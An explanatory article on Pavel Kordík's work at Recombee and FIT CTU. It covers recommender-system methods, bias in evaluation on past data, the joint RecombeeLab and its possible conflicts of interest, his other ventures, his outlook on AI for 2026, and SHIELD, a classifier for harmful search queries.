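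A newer method has overtaken CompresSAE for embeddings learned from interactions. *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions* (2026) describes Compressed ELSA, which learns short embeddings during training instead of compressing them afterwards, and reports better accuracy for the same storage. In his slides, Kordík credits this work to Vančura, Spišák, Alves and Peška, so he is apparently not an author. CompresSAE remains useful for text embeddings, including those of items nobody has clicked on yet.

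### Why tests on past data can mislead

The published tests of beeFormer used recorded data, as most research on recommender systems does. These data depend on what the system running at the time showed users. If a film site has shown Jana only comedies, a new model that recommends more comedies scores well, but one that recommends a documentary gets no credit, even if she would love it, because she never had a chance to click on it.

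Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023), in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, proposed two corrections. The first is to predict each choice only from the user's earlier choices, since a live system cannot see the future. The second is to give less credit for popular items. A correct prediction counts in proportion to

p^(−β)

where p is the item's relative popularity and β sets the strength of the correction. With β = 0, all items count equally. With β = 0.3, the best value in the study, a correct prediction counts about four times as much as one for an item that is 100 times more popular.

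The researchers ran five models for each of five live services: a liquor shop, a pet store, a fashion shop, a supplier of African goods and a video streaming service. Over 18 days, the model that scored best on past data also had the highest click-through rate in 12.86% of cases with the standard test and 34.29% with the corrected test.

A random choice among five models would be right 20% of the time, so the standard test was worse than guessing. The corrected test was better but still wrong in about two cases out of three. The evidence is also limited, because the percentages represent 9 and 24 correct choices out of only 70 combinations of five services and 14 recommendation-list lengths, and results for the same service are closely related. The team also chose the best β on the same data, which probably inflated the result. The paper won the best-paper award at its workshop, according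 to Kordík's website.

No scoring rule can recover clicks on items that users never saw, but a live system can collect them by sometimes showing items it is unsure about. In his slides, Kordík explains one way to do this, called Thompson sampling. The system keeps a range of plausible click rates for each item, draws a rate at random from each range, and recommends the item with the highest draw. An item with 300 clicks from 1,000 showings has a narrow range around 30%. A new item could have any click rate, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is shown. Its range narrows as results come in.

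In 2025, Žid, Alves and Kordík applied this to marketing emails. They used a linear autoencoder to score new email templates and Thompson sampling to choose which batches of people would receive them. They aimed to send fewer emails while keeping the open rate high.

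## Linking universities with companies, and public statements on AI

Many of the papers behind Recombee's methods come from RecombeeLab, which the company and FIT CTU run jointly in the faculty's Department of Applied Mathematics. Kordík calls bringing academic research and industry together his core mission, and the laboratory is the clearest example of it.

### How RecombeeLab works

Recombee supplies problems, money, data and computing power. According to *Advancing Your Career in Artificial Intelligence with prg.ai and Recombee* (Harazimova, 2021), the company offers funding, data, computing resources and infrastructure for online experiments (tests of a method on live users) to employees who want to develop their skills. It also supports doctoral students financially, according to Recombee's *Community Contributions*. The lab also has an Nvidia DGX, a computer built for training AI models.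 In the slides for a January 2024 talk, *Jak velké jazykové modely pomáhají uživatelům s doporučeními relevantních položek?*, Kordík (2024) wrote that it was used for student projects and for training and testing small models such as ELSA.

Students and researchers design the models, run the experiments and write the papers. Some belong to both organisations. Petr Kasalický, first author on the CompresSAE paper, began working with Recombee through the lab and then started an industrial doctorate, in which he studies at CTU with the company's support. Recombee and CTU also offer joint postdoctoral posts. Rodrigo Alves joined Recombee from Germany in 2022 and is now its head of research and an assistant professor at FIT CTU.

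In *Recombeelab's 2023 Research Publications*, Alves (2024) divided the lab's work into basic research, which has no immediate use in view, general methods, and practical projects, which often start from a customer's needs. One basic paper was on how accurately an algorithm can fill in the missing entries of an interaction matrix when the data contain little noise. A practical one was on a way to guarantee each group of items or people a share of the visible places in a ranking. On a job site whose past data favour men for senior posts, for example, this would keep some women on the first screen.

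Work done with a client, The Telegraph, for its newsroom was later presented at a research workshop. According to Kordík's seminar slides, a model converts each article into a few active features, and a language model describes the segment that each feature represents. Editors can then see which segments of readers engage with which topics, and track changes in interest in subjects such as Formula 1 or Conservative politics.

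The researchers publish under their own names, often with academics from elsewhere. The lab's partners include Ladislav Peška's group at Charles University, TU Kaiserslautern in Germany and SMU in Singapore. Of the nine papers in Alves's review of 2023, Alves co-wrote five and Kordík four. His review of 2024, which Recombee published in February 2025, lists six papers, five with Alves as an author and one with Kordík. Alves may have chosen the papers for both reviews, but by 2024 he seems to have been more involved than Kordík in the lab's published research.

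A separate team at the company turns promising results into product features. Recombee also publishes code for several methods, including ELSA, beeFormer and CompresSAE, so other researchers and even competitors can use them.

### A university post and a company to run

Kordík argues on his website that the most important innovations come from research applied to real problems, and that close links between universities and companies bring new algorithms quickly to services with millions of users. In 2022 he described start-ups as an ideal way to move knowledge out of universities, according to *When AI recommends what to buy*.

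The live test of CompresSAE is good evidence for Kordík's view, because few university groups could reach millions of users without a company. Students get realistic data and a possible job, while Recombee gets new methods and a chance to see potential employees at work.

The same arrangement can create conflicts of interest, because Kordík has duties to both the university and the company. A supervisor should choose a thesis topic for what the student can learn from it, but a chief executive gains if the thesis improves the company's product. A student may want to publish a result that the company would rather keep from competitors, and may hesitate to argue with a supervisor who could also offer a job.

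Some of the theses he supervises are in Recombee's field. For example, FIT CTU's *Dissertation theses* includes Ondřej Šofr's 2018 bachelor's thesis on recommending music. Such overlap is hard to avoid, since a student interested in recommender systems would naturally choose a supervisor who works on them.

In 2023 Kordík was the faculty's vice-dean for cooperation with industry while he led a company that shared a laboratory with the faculty. The main question is whether someone else at the faculty negotiated and reviewed the laboratory's terms. The overlap is not evidence that he misused either post.

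A second academic reviews each thesis, as Tomáš Kalvoda did for Šofr's. This review limits a supervisor's influence over the assessment but not over the choice of topic. Publishing papers and code also limits how much the company can keep to itself.

### Other ventures

Kordík has co-founded four other organisations that connect universities, companies or schools with AI.

The first, experts.ai (2017), is an online platform where research teams present their results, services and technology for licensing. A food manufacturer that wants to detect damaged packaging in photographs could use it to look for a suitable laboratory. Universities can also add its search box to their own websites. FIT CTU has one on its Data Science Laboratory page, with a note that UNICO operates it. Kordík's website lists experts.ai among the keywords for CapTTict, the EU technology transfer project he leads at CTU.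 This suggests that the project is somehow connected to a platform he co-founded, so the question of overlapping roles extends beyond Recombee.

In 2019 he co-founded the non-profit prg.ai, which tries to make Prague a European centre for AI by coordinating universities, companies and public institutions. Its Minor programme lets students combine bachelor's and master's courses in AI, and Kasalický completed it in 2021 before starting his doctorate.

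Another non-profit, aidetem.cz ("AI for children", 2021), introduces children to AI. Kordík is its technical adviser and has helped develop an application called Tiny. Recombee supports both non-profits.

The newest venture, edumatch.ai (2024), uses a recommender system and AI agents to match students with opportunities in companies. A company can reach students at several universities through one service. The idea continues his 2013 web portal for students and companies and his later research with Čeněk Žid on recommending jobs.

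His website describes the aims of these ventures but gives no figures for contracts, pupils or students placed, so their effect is hard to judge.

### RecSys 2025 in Prague

Prague hosted the 19th ACM Conference on Recommender Systems (RecSys), the main annual conference in Kordík's field, from 22 to 26 September 2025. Kordík was a general co-chair, with Mária Bieliková of the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies and Markus Schedl of Johannes Kepler University Linz. More than 1,000 people took part, and the conference accepted 19% of submissions, according to CTU (2025). Kordík estimated that about 60% of the participants came from industry.

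Alves led the industrial programme, which had more than twice as many contributions as in previous years. Speakers from companies including Google DeepMind discussed how to run large language models at scale and what quantum computers might do for recommendation.

Researchers from FIT CTU and RecombeeLab presented several papers, including one on CompresSAE that Kordík co-wrote. At such conferences, programme chairs normally manage paper selection separately from the general chairs, so his position need not have affected the decision.

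CTU's press release described Kordík only as a member of the faculty. It credited "colleagues from the technology startup Recombee" with helping to bring the conference to Prague but didn't mention that he runs the company. Readers needed to know that to see his commercial interest in the event. Kordík usually discloses his role himself, as he did in his seminar slides.

### His outlook for 2026

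Kordík's fullest recent statement about AI in general is *AI News and Outlook for 2026*, which he published on Recombee's blog on 17 December 2025. He wrote that after more than 25 years in the field, he found its pace hard to keep up with.

He began with how to measure intelligence, particularly with the ARC-AGI tests. A typical puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, for example, every blue shape might slide to the nearest edge and turn red. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 often requires several rules at once, and ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games whose goal the player has to discover.

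By the end of 2025, models had scored above 90% on the first version but still had trouble combining rules on the second. Kordík concluded from this that AI was "great at pattern matching but still weak at robust reasoning" and at open-ended learning, in which a system keeps acquiring new skills without a fixed list of tasks.

He also argued that better procedures were bringing more progress than larger models. His main example was the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it, improves it and repeats. The best teams in the 2025 ARC Prize contest used such loops, along with extra training during the test and artificial training data. Another example was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has only 27 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from 1,000 examples. It beat much larger models on some reasoning tests by applying the same small network repeatedly.

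The preference fits his own research, since GAME also improved its candidates over repeated rounds. He himself linked teams of AI agents to his earlier work, writing that diversity matters as much in them as in ensembles. Such teams do well on work that divides into independent parts. In one financial application, a team with separate researcher, analyst and executor roles did 81% better than a single agent. But on tasks where each step depends on the last, coordination overhead can make a team do worse.

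His evidence against scale is mixed. He acknowledged that large commercial models such as GPT-5.2 still beat the small, elegant systems by a wide margin. He also cited SIMA 2, a DeepMind agent that plays 3D games almost as well as people, whereas an unmodified Gemini model succeeded only 3–7% of the time. But SIMA 2 is built on a Gemini model, so the comparison shows how much further training can add to a large model, not that a small one would have done as well.

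For 2026, he predicted more tests set in interactive environments and growing competition between general-purpose humanoid robots and specialised machines. Several of his predictions are too vague to check. For example, he wrote that cloud services offering reasoning or memory as components would "explode", but gave no figure by which to judge the prediction.

Kordík expected that after 2026 digital assistants would "advocate, plan, and act on our behalf". He predicted that people with better assistants would become more efficient and competitive, and that reliable information would become a greater advantage. He thought people would need time and careful experiments to find good ways of working with such systems. Overall, he thought AI "is likely to bring more good than harm" if people handle it well.

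### Lectures and a podcast

Kordík returned to the same themes in a public lecture in Czech on 10 March 2026. The summary in FIT CTU's *Informatic evening* lists the limits that ARC-AGI tests reveal, the reasons enlarging models is not enough, and the move from generating text to acting in the physical world.

In his January 2024 slides, Kordík argued that a shop or streaming service has to combine language models with a recommender system. A language model can interpret a customer's request, but the service must also answer quickly, follow changes in the catalogue and serve millions of users at a reasonable cost.

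He was also a guest on the podcast *Jedničky a nuly* ("Ones and Zeros") in December 2024. The University of West Bohemia (UWB) summarised the subject as how AI is changing content creation and influencing industry. The podcast belongs to his own faculty (CTU, 2024).

The December 2025 outlook discusses risk only in general terms, with a call for careful experiments and the condition that people handle the technology well. It takes no position on regulation or on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

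### SHIELD, a filter for harmful searches

Kordík has worked on a safety problem in online marketplaces, harmful search queries. A simple filter blocks queries that contain forbidden words, but modern semantic search matches meanings, so a customer can still find an illegal product by describing it without naming it.

In 2025, Spaček, Vančura and Kordík introduced SHIELD, a method for flagging harmful or sensitive search queries. Language models write realistic examples of such queries. A reward model, which scores the quality of text, selects the best examples, and a classifier learns from them which queries to flag. Generating the examples avoids having to collect large numbers of real harmful searches, which may be rare and private.

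Kordík's seminar slides compare three ways to classify the queries:

| Method | Accuracy | Errors per 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 93.2% | 680 |
| Similarity of meaning (semantic search with FAISS) | 96.5% | 350 |
| Trained text classifier (MoralBERT) | 98.4% | 160 |

The trained classifier made about three-quarters fewer errors than keyword matching. But accuracy alone is a poor guide to how it would perform in a real shop, because if only 200 of 10,000 queries were harmful, a filter that blocked nothing would be 98% accurate. A shop would need to know how many harmful queries the classifier misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. It would also need a test on real customers' searches, because people may phrase harmful requests differently than a language model does.
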